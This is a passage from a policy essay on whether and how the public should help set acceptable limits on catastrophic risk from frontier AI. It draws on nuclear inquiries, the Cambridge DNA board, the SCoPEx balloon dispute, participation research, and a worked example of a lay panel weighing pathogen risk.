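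Still, Britain had institutions that frontier AI mostly lacks. The Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw the regulator, had nine members representing employers, employees, local authorities and the public, plus a chairman chosen by a minister. The regulator could refuse a license, and it left Parliament and the public to weigh nuclear power's benefits against its risks. At an AI company, the executives who receive the risk estimate usually also decide whether the benefits justify the risk.

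Decisions on nuclear power were also much slower than changes to AI safety policies. In a debate recorded in Hansard (1987), the opposition MP Stanley Orme complained that Britain hadn't ordered a power station for eight years, and that the government had refused to decide on any until it reached a decision on Sizewell. METR lists five versions of Anthropic's safety policy from 2026 alone, so a two-year inquiry into one version would be out of date long before it finished. An inquiry into the general limit on risk would stay relevant longer, since the amount of risk people will tolerate needn't change with every new model.

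### A lay board for genetic research

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different sources. In the 1970s, some biologists worried that the technique could produce dangerous microbes. About 150 people met to discuss this at Asilomar, a conference center in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Nearly all were scientists, though 16 members of the press and four lawyers also attended. The participants decided that the work should proceed under containment matched to the hazard of each type of experiment. Frontier AI frameworks similarly call for stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, and they also come mostly from the people developing the models.

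The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, then issued guidelines with graded levels of physical containment. Levels P3 and P4 were for the more dangerous experiments.

Some residents of Cambridge, home to Harvard and MIT, weren't satisfied with this. After two public hearings in 1976, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. Less dangerous experiments could continue. The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a board to examine the hazards.

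Some people wanted Sullivan to appoint supporters and opponents of the research along with a few neutral citizens. Sullivan rejected this, apparently because it would set the members against each other, and in August named nine lay residents with two months to report, according to The Harvard Crimson. They included a nun who worked as a hospital nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, a scholar of urban development and a physician. None had experience of biological research. (Accounts differ on how many served, with later reports giving seven or eight.)

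Cambridge Day reports that the board ran itself like a jury, heard arguments from both sides, and met twice a week for four months. That is about 35 meetings over roughly twice the time Sullivan had allowed.

The members agreed that research at the P3 level could go ahead, with safeguards beyond the federal ones. The Harvard Crimson reported that the biochemist Matthew Meselson and George Wald, a prominent critic of the research, praised the members when they presented this verdict in January 1977. The council then debated an ordinance based on their recommendations. Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, reports that an amendment by the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, for a complete ban on the research failed. The council, which had earlier split 5–4 over a temporary halt, then ratified the recommendations as permanent rules by a vote of 9–0, with Vellucci in favor.

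Cambridge's extra safeguards covered people whom the scientists' rules had partly overlooked. According to the National Library of Medicine, the city required the committees overseeing the research to include representatives of laboratory technicians as well as scientists, and required specific safety training for people doing the work. Technicians would be among the first to get sick if something escaped, and would probably notice sloppy habits that a senior professor would miss.

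The Cambridge case is strong evidence that ordinary people can judge a technical hazard if they have enough time. It is also evidence against the idea that a lay body will stop whatever frightens it. But Cambridge is only one city, and an unusual one, with two major research universities. Cambridge Day reports that the scientists who favored the research had the more polished argument and the existing data on their side. If the polish was mainly what persuaded people, the verdict is weaker evidence of the board's judgment. An AI company would have an even bigger advantage over its critics in money and staff.

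The board's pace would suit frontier AI better than that of the British inquiries. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, so a standing board that met twice a week could examine one report before the next came out. Such a board could also copy the council's moratorium, which delayed only the riskiest experiments.

An AI board would have a harder time getting evidence than the Cambridge board, which could hear both sides of a largely open scientific debate. METR's published assessment lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative because Anthropic removed it, and some results on pathogens would be dangerous to share at all. Members of an AI board could sign confidentiality agreements, but then other residents would have to trust them much as they now have to trust METR.

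The larger obstacle is that no city or country contains everyone at risk from an AI model. Cambridge had authority over the laboratories, and many of the people who would be exposed first if a microbe escaped lived there. San Francisco could appoint a board to examine the AI companies based there, and the board might well do useful work, but its members would have no better claim to speak for people in Lagos than the companies' executives do.

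### The balloon test in Sweden

Some scientists think that spraying tiny particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) was a plan to study this on a small scale. The Keutsch Group, which ran the project, wanted to launch a balloon from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, in June 2021. It said the flight would only test the equipment, without releasing any particles.

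The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, joined Swedish environmental organizations in asking the project's independent advisory committee to cancel the flight. Its *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* is mostly about the technology the project could lead to, rather than the balloon itself. The council said this technology carried "risks of catastrophic consequences".

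The advisory committee recommended suspending the flight, which MIT's *Geoengineering researchers have halted plans for a balloon launch in Sweden* (2021) called an unexpected move. The Harvard Crimson reported that the Swedish Space Corporation, which was to manage the launch, dropped it after talking to geoengineering experts, stakeholders and the committee. The researchers said they fully supported suspending test flights until the committee could make a final recommendation based on public engagement in Sweden.

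This can be seen as a case where engagement worked. The team and its committee had planned to invite public views once the tests that released particles began. *An Indigenous Group's Objection to Geoengineering Spurs a Debate About Social Justice* reports that the Saami Council's letters led them to put engagement before any further tests. People worried about the technology were heard while it was still easy to stop. NIST similarly advises starting engagement early enough to help decide whether to pursue a project at all.

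A critic could reply that a promise to consult turned into a veto, and that a fairly small group used it to block research with almost no direct risk. A balloon that releases nothing is about as dangerous as other research balloons. The people who might benefit most from knowing whether the technology works, such as farmers in countries that are already dangerously hot, had no comparable role in the decision. The Saami Council's *Indigenous Peoples call on Harvard to shut down the SCoPEx project* records that Indigenous groups then asked Harvard to end the project. The committee postponed the project until 2022 to allow time for reviews, and in 2024 Harvard abandoned it without flying the balloon.

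Which reading is more convincing depends on what people were deciding. The objection was out of proportion if the question was whether to fly a balloon. But if they were deciding whether to start developing a way to change everybody's climate, an early test was a sensible place to object, because a project is harder to stop once money and careers depend on it. Neither Harvard nor the Swedish Space Corporation had a process that could settle that larger question, so the dispute over the technology became a dispute over the balloon flight. Cambridge handled this better because its board had a defined question and a deadline, and an elected council made the decision afterwards.

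SCoPEx resembles frontier AI more closely than the other cases do in that large-scale use of the technology could affect people everywhere. The project also shows how easily such work can move to another country. The Harvard Crimson reported that David Keith, a Harvard professor on the project, said the group was considering moving the test to the United States. According to the Saami Council, the project had already canceled a flight planned there because of Indigenous protests. An AI developer that met resistance in one country could likewise train or release its model from another.

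Two differences would weaken objectors in the case of AI. Harvard needed another organization to launch its balloon, and that organization could refuse, whereas a developer with its own computers can often release a model without asking anyone. AI developers also have competitors who may release something similar within months, so each developer loses more by waiting.

The critic's point also applies to AI safety research. Suppose a company wants to test whether a model can help beginners grow a harmless microbe that behaves like a dangerous one. The test may sound alarming and could attract protests, but without it the company would know less about whether it needs stronger safeguards. A public body with power over frontier AI would need a way to treat such a test differently from the model's release.

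### What comparisons of many cases have found

Studies that compare many cases of public participation are valuable because a few well-known cases can support almost any conclusion. The most authoritative such study is the National Research Council's *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008). The Environmental Protection Agency and other federal agencies requested it to learn whether, and under what conditions, participation achieves what people want from it.

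According to *Public involvement usually leads to better environmental decision making* (2008), a news release on the council's review, the main finding was that well-managed participation improves the quality of agencies' decisions and makes them more legitimate in the eyes of the people affected. Greater legitimacy makes it more likely that an agency can carry out its decision effectively.

The finding depends on how well the participation is done. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Research Council* (2008) quotes the review's warning that participation done poorly "has done more harm than good". An AI company therefore shouldn't assume that a token consultation is harmless. People who spend several evenings on a consultation and then see no effect may trust the company less than if it had never asked them.

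The Federation of American Scientists' *Public Participation in Environmental Decisionmaking* highlights two of the review's conditions for success. An agency must be committed to using the process to inform its actions. The power to define the questions and shape how participation works is also "critical". AI companies' trials have done rather badly on the second condition because the companies kept that power.

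The format of participation also affects how much influence the public has. According to the chapter on formats in the National Academies version of the review, ordinary comment periods may or may not influence decisions, and information-exchange meetings allow more interaction but still leave little room for public influence. Advisory committees and similar groups give people a more active part. The nuclear cases fit this pattern fairly well. Written comments had little visible effect in either country, while the Hinkley Point inquiry, where the regulator's document came under sustained questioning, led to a change in one number.

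Beierle and Cayford, in *Democracy in Practice*, reached similar conclusions from 239 published case studies, which cover 30 years of public involvement in environmental decisions. They looked at how far each process met five goals, which Beierle and Cayford list in an earlier paper:

- bringing public values into decisions
- improving the substance of decisions
- resolving conflict among competing interests
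- building trust in institutions
- educating and informing the public

They found that participation had improved environmental policy, educated people, and helped to resolve conflict and mistrust. Intensive processes, in which participants worked on a problem together, did best. The participants' motivation and the agency's responsiveness were important for success, which is much the same as the National Research Council's point about commitment.

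These goals can conflict, because a group might resolve a dispute by agreeing on something vague that protects nobody. In a related paper on the quality of such decisions, Beierle cites a suggestion that stakeholder groups should aim less for consensus and more for competent problem-solving, even if not everybody accepts the result. This seems right for catastrophic risk. A board that votes 7–2 for a clear limit on pathogen risk would be more useful to a developer than one that unanimously asks for "appropriate" safeguards, because the developer could test its models against the limit.

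The main weakness of this research is that none of the cases were experiments, so researchers can't see what would have happened in the same dispute without an intensive process. Agencies may also choose intensive processes for disputes that were likely to end well anyway.

A made-up example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose that easy disputes end well 80% of the time and hard ones 30% of the time, whatever the agency does. Agencies use intensive panels for 80 easy disputes and 20 hard ones, and ordinary hearings for 20 easy disputes and 80 hard ones. The panels will succeed in 70 of their 100 disputes and the hearings in 40, even though the format made no difference.

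Beierle and Cayford's use of published case studies could distort the results further, because people are probably more likely to write about a process that did something remarkable, good or bad, than about a dull series of hearings. Case-study writers may also have helped run the process, or admired the people who did. These problems don't average out over 239 cases, because they can push many of the cases in the same direction.

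There is still fairly good evidence that agencies do better when they listen to participants. The two large reviews agree on this, and the opposite would be surprising, though the reviews aren't fully independent because the National Research Council's review cites Beierle and Cayford's work. The evidence on how much participation improves a decision is much weaker.

The findings are also less certain to apply to frontier AI because the studies are about environmental decisions. Many of these decisions concern a particular river, forest or waste site, where people nearby know the place well and an agency has legal authority over it. Local knowledge can improve the substance of a decision about a polluted river, since an angler may know where the fish are dying, but it would rarely improve an estimate of how much an AI model helps someone build a weapon.

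Of Beierle and Cayford's five goals, bringing public values into decisions probably transfers best to AI, because the acceptable level of catastrophic risk is largely a question of values. Improving the substance of decisions is the hardest goal to check. Regulators can measure whether a river gets cleaner after a decision. But if an AI developer adopts a stricter limit and no pandemic follows, that would be weak evidence that the limit was good, because there would probably have been no pandemic under the looser limit either.

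## Arguments for and against a public say in catastrophic-risk decisions

The public has a good claim to help decide how much catastrophic risk from AI is acceptable, but a much weaker claim to estimate how large the risk is. Careful design can answer many common objections to public involvement, including those about expertise, secrecy and time. The harder problems are that no existing institution represents everyone at risk and that value judgments also affect the experts' estimates.

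### Three reasons for participation

Much of the writing on public participation in risk decisions relies on three reasons given in 1990 by Daniel Fiorino, who advised the US Environmental Protection Agency on policy. Fiorino thought that the standard ways of evaluating environmental risk reflected technocratic values more than democratic ones. As arguments, the reasons run roughly as follows:

1. Normative. People have a claim to a say in decisions that expose them to serious danger. Releasing a powerful AI model could expose everybody to serious danger, so everybody has a claim to a say.
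2. Substantive. Outsiders notice things that experts miss, and decisions that take those things into account are likely to be better.
3. Instrumental. People trust decisions more when the public took part in them, and trusted decisions are easier to carry out.

The normative argument doesn't require the public to have special knowledge, so it remains strong for risks that fall on everyone. But it can't require everyone's consent, because one refusal among eight billion people would then block every technology that could harm a stranger. A patient waiting for a new drug could also object that holding a model back exposes people like them to danger. At most, the argument gives people a claim to a fair part in a collective decision, and it leaves open whether voting in elections is enough.

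In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) argue that experts can't settle such questions alone. Proof that a one-in-a-million risk was the right limit would justify imposing that limit on people who disagreed. But nobody can prove this, because reasonable people disagree about values and even about whether questions of value have correct answers. Democratic approaches are meant to make up for the missing proof by giving everyone affected a say.

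Steingrüber and Baum apply the argument to the choice of which values to build into AI systems, and they aren't sure it succeeds. Among other things, it requires that an AI system's values can coerce its users, which is doubtful for a chatbot that people can stop using. The argument is stronger for an engineered pandemic, since nobody can opt out of one. Imposing a risk takes a choice away from people, though it isn't quite coercion because it doesn't force them to do anything.

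The substantive argument is much weaker, at least as a reason to ask the public how likely a catastrophe is. Its best-known mathematical support is Condorcet's jury theorem, which applies when voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If each voter has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. But if each has a 40% chance, the majority of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time.

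Most people have no good basis for judging whether a model could help a beginner grow a virus, and many would get their opinion from the same news stories. So neither of the theorem's conditions is likely to hold. Steingrüber and Baum point out that experts could also use the theorem by voting among themselves. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, and the question of how much risk to accept may not have one.

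Outsiders can still raise considerations that experts leave out, as Slovic argued about consent. Fiorino (1989), in *Technical and Democratic Values in Risk Analysis*, adds whether a danger could disrupt community life. For example, an expert might compare two pandemics by the number of deaths, while a lay group might also ask which would do more lasting damage to people's trust in each other.

The instrumental argument is more useful to governments than to companies. A developer can often release a model without anyone's cooperation, but a government needs public support to keep a strict limit in place once it becomes burdensome. The argument also isn't sufficient on its own, because a consultation could lead people to trust an untrustworthy company.

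### Expertise, secrecy and time

*Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) responds to the common objection that ordinary people don't understand the science. It argues that they don't need to assess the science directly, provided they can tell which experts are trustworthy and what those experts agree on. Using global warming as its example, the paper argues that anyone with an ordinary education and web access can do this easily. It also acknowledges that surveys showed a gap between public opinion and the scientific consensus, so evidently many people don't do it.

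A panel that spent several days on the task would probably do better than the general public. But this method requires a consensus, which is the bigger difficulty because experts' estimates of catastrophic risk from AI vary widely.

Expert disagreement can also make a dispute worse. Fiorino's *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* describes a study by Nelkin of arguments over a nuclear plant in upstate New York and a new runway at Boston's airport. People mostly trusted whichever experts supported their own position. Fiorino also describes a proposal from Brooks that could reduce this problem. Lay juries or citizens' commissions would study an issue in depth, question experts, and be shielded from lobbyists and the media. Members chosen by lot would often start without a position to defend. Brooks would use such bodies only for selected issues, which seems sensible given how much work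 they involve.

A second objection is that some of the evidence is too dangerous to share. This is a good reason to withhold the details of how a model could help somebody make a weapon, but a lay panel doesn't need them to decide what chance of a million deaths is acceptable. Secrecy does make it harder for the panel to know whether the experts' estimates are honest. Independent specialists with security clearance could check them. Somebody outside the company should decide what to withhold, because companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy.

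The third objection is that public deliberation takes months, while a company may have to decide about a new model within days. But the company could ask a panel to set the limit in advance, for example in the spring for any model finished in the fall. The panel could meet again later to judge whether the company had kept to the limit. It could also agree on what executives may do in an unforeseen emergency.

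DemocracyNext, an organization that favors selection by lot, suggests that deliberation may "slow things down just enough" to reach legitimate decisions that take safety into account. The delay could prevent a catastrophe, but it could also hold up a vaccine while a less careful competitor releases a similar model.

### Token or captured consultation

Participation washing is a risk whenever a company runs its own consultation, and organized groups can also capture the process. In *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process*, Fiorino argues that the American participation movement of the 1960s and 1970s replaced discussion with litigation and reinforced the idea that people have to act through organized interest groups.

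Selection by lot makes it harder to pack a panel, but it doesn't determine who writes the briefing or what happens to the recommendations. An independent organizer whose funding doesn't depend on the result could handle the briefing. The company could promise to answer each recommendation by a fixed date and give reasons for any it rejected. That promise would be stronger in the company's safety framework, because the company could then face penalties in California for breaking it.

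But a company could do all of this and still reject every recommendation. For the panel to have power, someone has to commit in advance to accepting its answer, at least within certain bounds.

### Should the public act through government instead?

The most general criticism of public participation in AI comes from Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, who opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI, from development to deployment. Himmelreich makes five objections:

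- The call for participation rests on weak grounds, because it doesn't answer a demand for legitimacy.
- Participation overlaps with existing ways of governing.
- It takes a lot of resources, which leads to injustices.
- It is morally short-sighted, so it creates oversights and moral problems of its own.
- It is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate the call for it.

These objections are fairly persuasive against having the public help design every product. Minor choices, such as a chatbot's default font, don't need a citizens' panel, and people with free time and strong opinions would have too much influence over hundreds of small consultations. The objections are less persuasive against asking one panel about one risk limit, because the need for legitimacy is greater when people outside the company could die. A panel would also cost little by a developer's standards, since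 paying 60 people $300 a day for six days would come to $108,000, plus staff and travel.

In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to the skeptics more broadly. They identify eight common arguments against democratizing AI that they consider initially plausible but mistaken.

Himmelreich's point about overlap depends on what government is already doing. Government now does little about the level of acceptable risk, which the laws in force leave to each developer. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, acknowledges this in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writing that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing frontier risks. Lehane calls for "democratically accountable standards" and independent verification to replace this private system, and wants governments to set shared safety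 bars for when development should slow or stop. The statement supports Himmelreich's preference for public institutions, but it also shows that those institutions don't yet set the level of acceptable risk.

Himmelreich proposes making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. For frontier AI, this might mean a regulator that publishes its reasons, holds hearings and answers to a legislature. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has proposed a regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration that could require tests and audits, and block or reverse a model's release. Voters would have more control over such a body than over a company, although their control would be indirect.

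An elected government may not want this role, though. Austin describes how President Trump threatened to use criminal and regulatory power against AI companies if they tried to slow development, then hosted their leaders at the White House to sign a voluntary accord. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating several of the signatories. Austin objects that all this happened without legislation, a transparent process or a public vote. Elections gave the president authority without giving voters a way to express a view on catastrophic risk in particular.

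Austin also criticizes the companies' alternative, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building to coordinate tests before release and the reporting of incidents. They say they modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. Austin argues that the brokers' system works only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, and that the AI body has no equivalent overseer. Austin thinks any system for governing AI should at least be representative, transparent and accountable.

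In the long run, a regulator that answers to a legislature is probably the right body to set the limit. A lay panel could advise it, as expert committees do. Until such a regulator exists, a company may be the only forum available, though a poor one, and consulting a well-run panel would be better than leaving the decision to the CEO alone. But legislators might then treat the company's panel as a reason to do nothing.

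### People in other countries and future people

A national government doesn't represent everyone at risk either, because people abroad have no vote on the limit it sets. A panel could include people from other countries, but the more of them it included, the less natural it would be for a national legislature to follow its advice.

Future people can't take part. A one-in-a-million chance of human extinction would mean about 8,000 expected deaths among people alive today, not counting everyone who would otherwise have been born later. Philosophers disagree about how much those future lives should count. A panel could ask some members to argue on behalf of future generations, though they would have to guess what those generations would want.

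According to Fiorino, Robert Reich would reserve public deliberation for decisions that are closely tied to social values or likely to have important effects on future generations. Decisions about catastrophic AI risk meet both criteria. Deliberation requires participants to explain their views, which makes long-term harm harder to ignore than in a quick poll, although future people still have no vote.

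No panel can claim the consent of everyone at risk, because it leaves out foreigners and future people. Companies leave them out too, so this objection is not a reason to prefer executives to a panel.

### Proposals for a global assembly

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, want to address the international problem directly. Their essay, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both frontier companies and national governments. They believe the assembly could help slow the race to build more powerful AI.

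In September 2026, Amodei called for a slower pace and OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, agreed within hours. Landemore and Tang argue that the race will continue anyway, because the American and Chinese governments each fear that slowing down would give the other an advantage. They compare this to a stag hunt, a situation in game theory where everyone does best by cooperating but will only cooperate if they trust the others to.

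Invented payoffs can illustrate the argument. Suppose two countries each get 10 if both slow down and 4 if both race. If only one races, it gets 6, because its lead comes with serious danger, and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the chance, in one country's view, that the other will slow down. Slowing down is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 6*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 2*p*. Slowing down is better if *p* is more than one half, so credible assurance that the other country will slow down could end the race.

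Now suppose a lone racer gets 12 instead of 6. Racing is then worth 4 + 8*p*, which is more than 10*p* even if the other country is certain to slow down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance alone can't solve it. The proposal therefore depends on whether governments think a lead in AI is worth less than a shared slowdown. Landemore and Tang think it is worth less, because a lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. A government that expects AI to bring lasting military dominance may disagree.

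According to Landemore and Tang, assurance requires verification and a witness that all sides find credible. They think evaluators with access to the companies could do the verifying, but doubt that evaluators engaged by the companies, using thresholds the companies set, would reassure a rival. An independent assembly might be more credible. It would still need specialists to tell it whether a country was cheating, so its credibility would partly depend on theirs.

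Landemore (2026) favors sortition, or choosing members by lot, and explains the idea on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare. In an assembly of 100 people drawn in proportion to the world's population, about four would be American and 17 Chinese. Neither country could easily accuse the other of controlling the assembly, but both might find it easy to ignore.

In August 2026, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, gave a fuller plan for consulting the world, with three stages:

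1. AI chatbots that already reach about a billion people would ask users what they want from AI, what it should never do and who should govern it. This could produce a draft statement within months, with results broken down by region.
2. People would discuss the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators, and improve it.
3. Local and national assemblies would consider the main issues, ideally alongside referendums. A global assembly would then approve, change or replace the earlier text.

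The plan answers the objection about time well, because each stage would produce something useful even if the next one never happened. Landemore compares the final text to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which has gained influence over decades. That is a realistic mandate for an international body, but it would work slowly. A company could finish many generations of models before ignoring the text did much damage to its reputation.

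Keeping the process independent would also be difficult. The first stage would use the platforms of the companies whose power the process is meant to limit. Landemore accepts that this would limit the draft's legitimacy and cites an Economist investigation which found that AI models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in 88 countries. The later stages, with human participants, are meant to correct this. Landemore wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly so that the companies don't control the process. But national governments control the United Nations, which fits poorly with the aim of keeping the assembly independent of them.

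Tang's experience in Taiwan is part of the case for the first two stages. Landemore, Tang and Andrew Sorota report in an earlier proposal in Fortune (2023) that digital consultations involved half of Taiwan's 23.5 million people and covered hundreds of polarizing issues, including how to regulate Uber. This is impressive evidence that online consultation can reach very many people, but it is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because a government can see how its taxi rules work and revise them but might not get a second chance after an engineered pandemic. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, introduces an interview with Tang by observing that polls give only a broad idea of what people would think of specific proposals, which is one reason to consider assemblies.

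The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, is building support more gradually. It wants to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation central to international AI governance. In July 2026, it launched a white paper and published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and in September it scheduled workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. Its goals cover AI in general, so its assemblies might discuss jobs or schools and never consider a risk limit.

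Some options are cheaper than a new global institution. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) includes the idea of an expert group that pays existing public assemblies to take up questions about AI. For example, a standing assembly on climate change could consider AI's effects on the environment, and one on public health could consider pandemic risk.

Another proposal, published by Tech Policy Press, would give a national panel leverage over AI developers. A randomly selected council would choose a few constitutions for AI models, and developers would have to adopt one to get federal contracts. The same method could work for a risk limit and wouldn't require an international agreement, but it would have less effect on a company that didn't need the government's business.

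An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on sortition and deliberation and too little on lasting democratic publics. The warning is useful to anyone designing an assembly, because its members go home after a few weekends and somebody else has to notice if a company ignores them. Newspapers, unions and political parties are better placed to keep pressing the company.

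### What Altman would accept

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Altman was talking about harms such as scams and major hacks when saying that the world should accept "some bad things" from AI. Altman argued that preventing all such harms would require severe limits on access to AI, and that people would then lose its benefits and some control over their own future. Altman would accept "bounded risks" in return for those benefits, but not "the really catastrophic risk", so the remark is a less direct challenge to demands for a public say than it sounds.

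Many people might agree with this, and it isn't obviously less democratic than a strict ban. But companies can rarely reduce the chance of a catastrophe to zero. If a model is very useful to biologists but has a one-in-100,000 chance of contributing to a pandemic, people could disagree about whether that risk is bounded or catastrophic. Altman also wants to accept only risks "that we understand", which leaves open who has to understand them and who decides whether that understanding is good enough.

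Altman's appeal to agency also covers only part of what people want from a democratic approach to AI. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between democratizing AI's use, development, profits and governance. Access to a powerful model gives people more control over their own work, but no control over the danger from other people's use of it. The paper treats governance as the main way to handle such trade-offs. A person could therefore share Altman's enthusiasm for wide access and still think that somebody other than OpenAI should decide its limits.

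### A worked example

Steingrüber and Baum conclude that a purely expert approach and a purely democratic one may both be inadequate, and suggest combining them. One way to do this is to have experts and the public answer different questions.

In an invented example, a company has nearly finished a model that is close to its threshold for helping a beginner make a known pathogen. It could release the model to everyone with filters on dangerous requests, limit it to vetted laboratories, or hold it back for a year. Specialists start by estimating the risk of open release:

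1. Each year, 200 people would seriously try to use the model for an attack.
2. The filters would fail to stop 5% of them, or ten people.
3. One in 1,000 of those people would make the pathogen because of the model's help.
4. One in ten successful attempts would cause an outbreak that killed about a million people.

Multiplying these numbers gives a 1-in-1,000 chance of such an outbreak each year, or 1,000 expected deaths. The specialists put the risk at 1 in 100,000 if only vetted laboratories have access. They also estimate how many lives the model would save by speeding up medical research.

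| Option | Chance per year of a million deaths | Expected deaths per year | Lives saved per year | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 lives |
| Vetted laboratories only | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 2,400 | 2,390 lives |
| Hold back for a year | None from this model | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On average, open release saves 1,610 more lives a year than limiting access, but it is 100 times as likely to kill a million people. Testing the model can make these estimates more accurate, but it can't show whether saving more lives on average is worth the higher risk of catastrophe.

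A panel of 60 people, chosen by lot from several countries, considers that question. The members see the table, learn how uncertain the estimates are, and hear from people who disagree about what the company should do. A patient group might argue for open release and a nurses' union for limited access. The members don't learn which pathogen the specialists studied, which steps the model helped with, or how anyone got past the filters.

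The company and the panel's independent organizer each choose a team of specialists with security clearance to check the estimates. Each team tells the panel whether anything in the secret material would change its advice, without revealing the material itself. Both teams think the true risk of each option could be ten times higher or lower than the estimate in the table.

The panel decides to accept at most a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of a million deaths, based on the pessimistic estimate, and only if the model saves at least 1,000 lives a year. The pessimistic estimate for open release is 1 in 100, which is 100 times too high. For vetted laboratories, it is 1 in 10,000, which just meets the limit. The company gives the laboratories access and can try again for open release if it develops much better filters.

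### Where the division breaks down

Expert and public questions overlap more than the example suggests. Nobody has good data on how many beginners would succeed in making a pathogen. A specialist who thinks that missing a danger is much worse than raising a false alarm might therefore say 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 1,000. That would make the final risk estimate ten times higher, even though the specialist was supposed to supply a fact.

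How to separate risk assessment from risk management is an old problem in risk analysis. Shrader-Frechette's *Evaluating the Expertise of Experts* describes a 1994 review in which a National Research Council committee charged that recent National Academy of Sciences studies had failed to keep the two adequately separate. The philosopher Matthew Brown argues that because values play a role in policy-relevant science, science itself should be under democratic control, though he accepts that modern political problems also require scientific control of policy. On this view, the public should be able to question how specialists made their estimates as well as decide what to do with them.

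The panel solves part of this problem by choosing the pessimistic estimate, since it then makes one of the hidden value judgments openly. Talking with the specialists would also help. In Fiorino's account, Brooks regards technical disputes as "inherently value-laden" and wants experts and generalists to keep talking. Panel members could ask the specialists to recalculate the risk under a more cautious assumption and see whether the result changed.

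Deciding which options to offer is also partly a value judgment. The company offered three, but it could perhaps have paid for a stockpile of vaccines before releasing the model. A panel that can only choose from the company's list has much less power than it seems, so it should be able to ask the specialists to assess other options.

Competition also complicates the panel's decision. The company might say that a rival will release a similar model in four months anyway. If this is true, holding the model back prevents less harm than the panel might think. But the company has a strong interest in making the claim, and outsiders would find it hard to check. Even if they confirmed it, the panel would still have to decide whether a rival's recklessness makes it acceptable for the company to add to the danger.

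The method works worst for loss of control over AI systems. Specialists can at least break a biological attack into steps and argue about each one. If one group thinks the chance of losing control of a model is 1 in 10 and another thinks it is 1 in a million, the company can't use a limit of 1 in 10,000 to decide what to do. The panel would have to answer other questions, such as whether a company should wait when its specialists disagree that much, and how strong the evidence of safety must be before it goes ahead.
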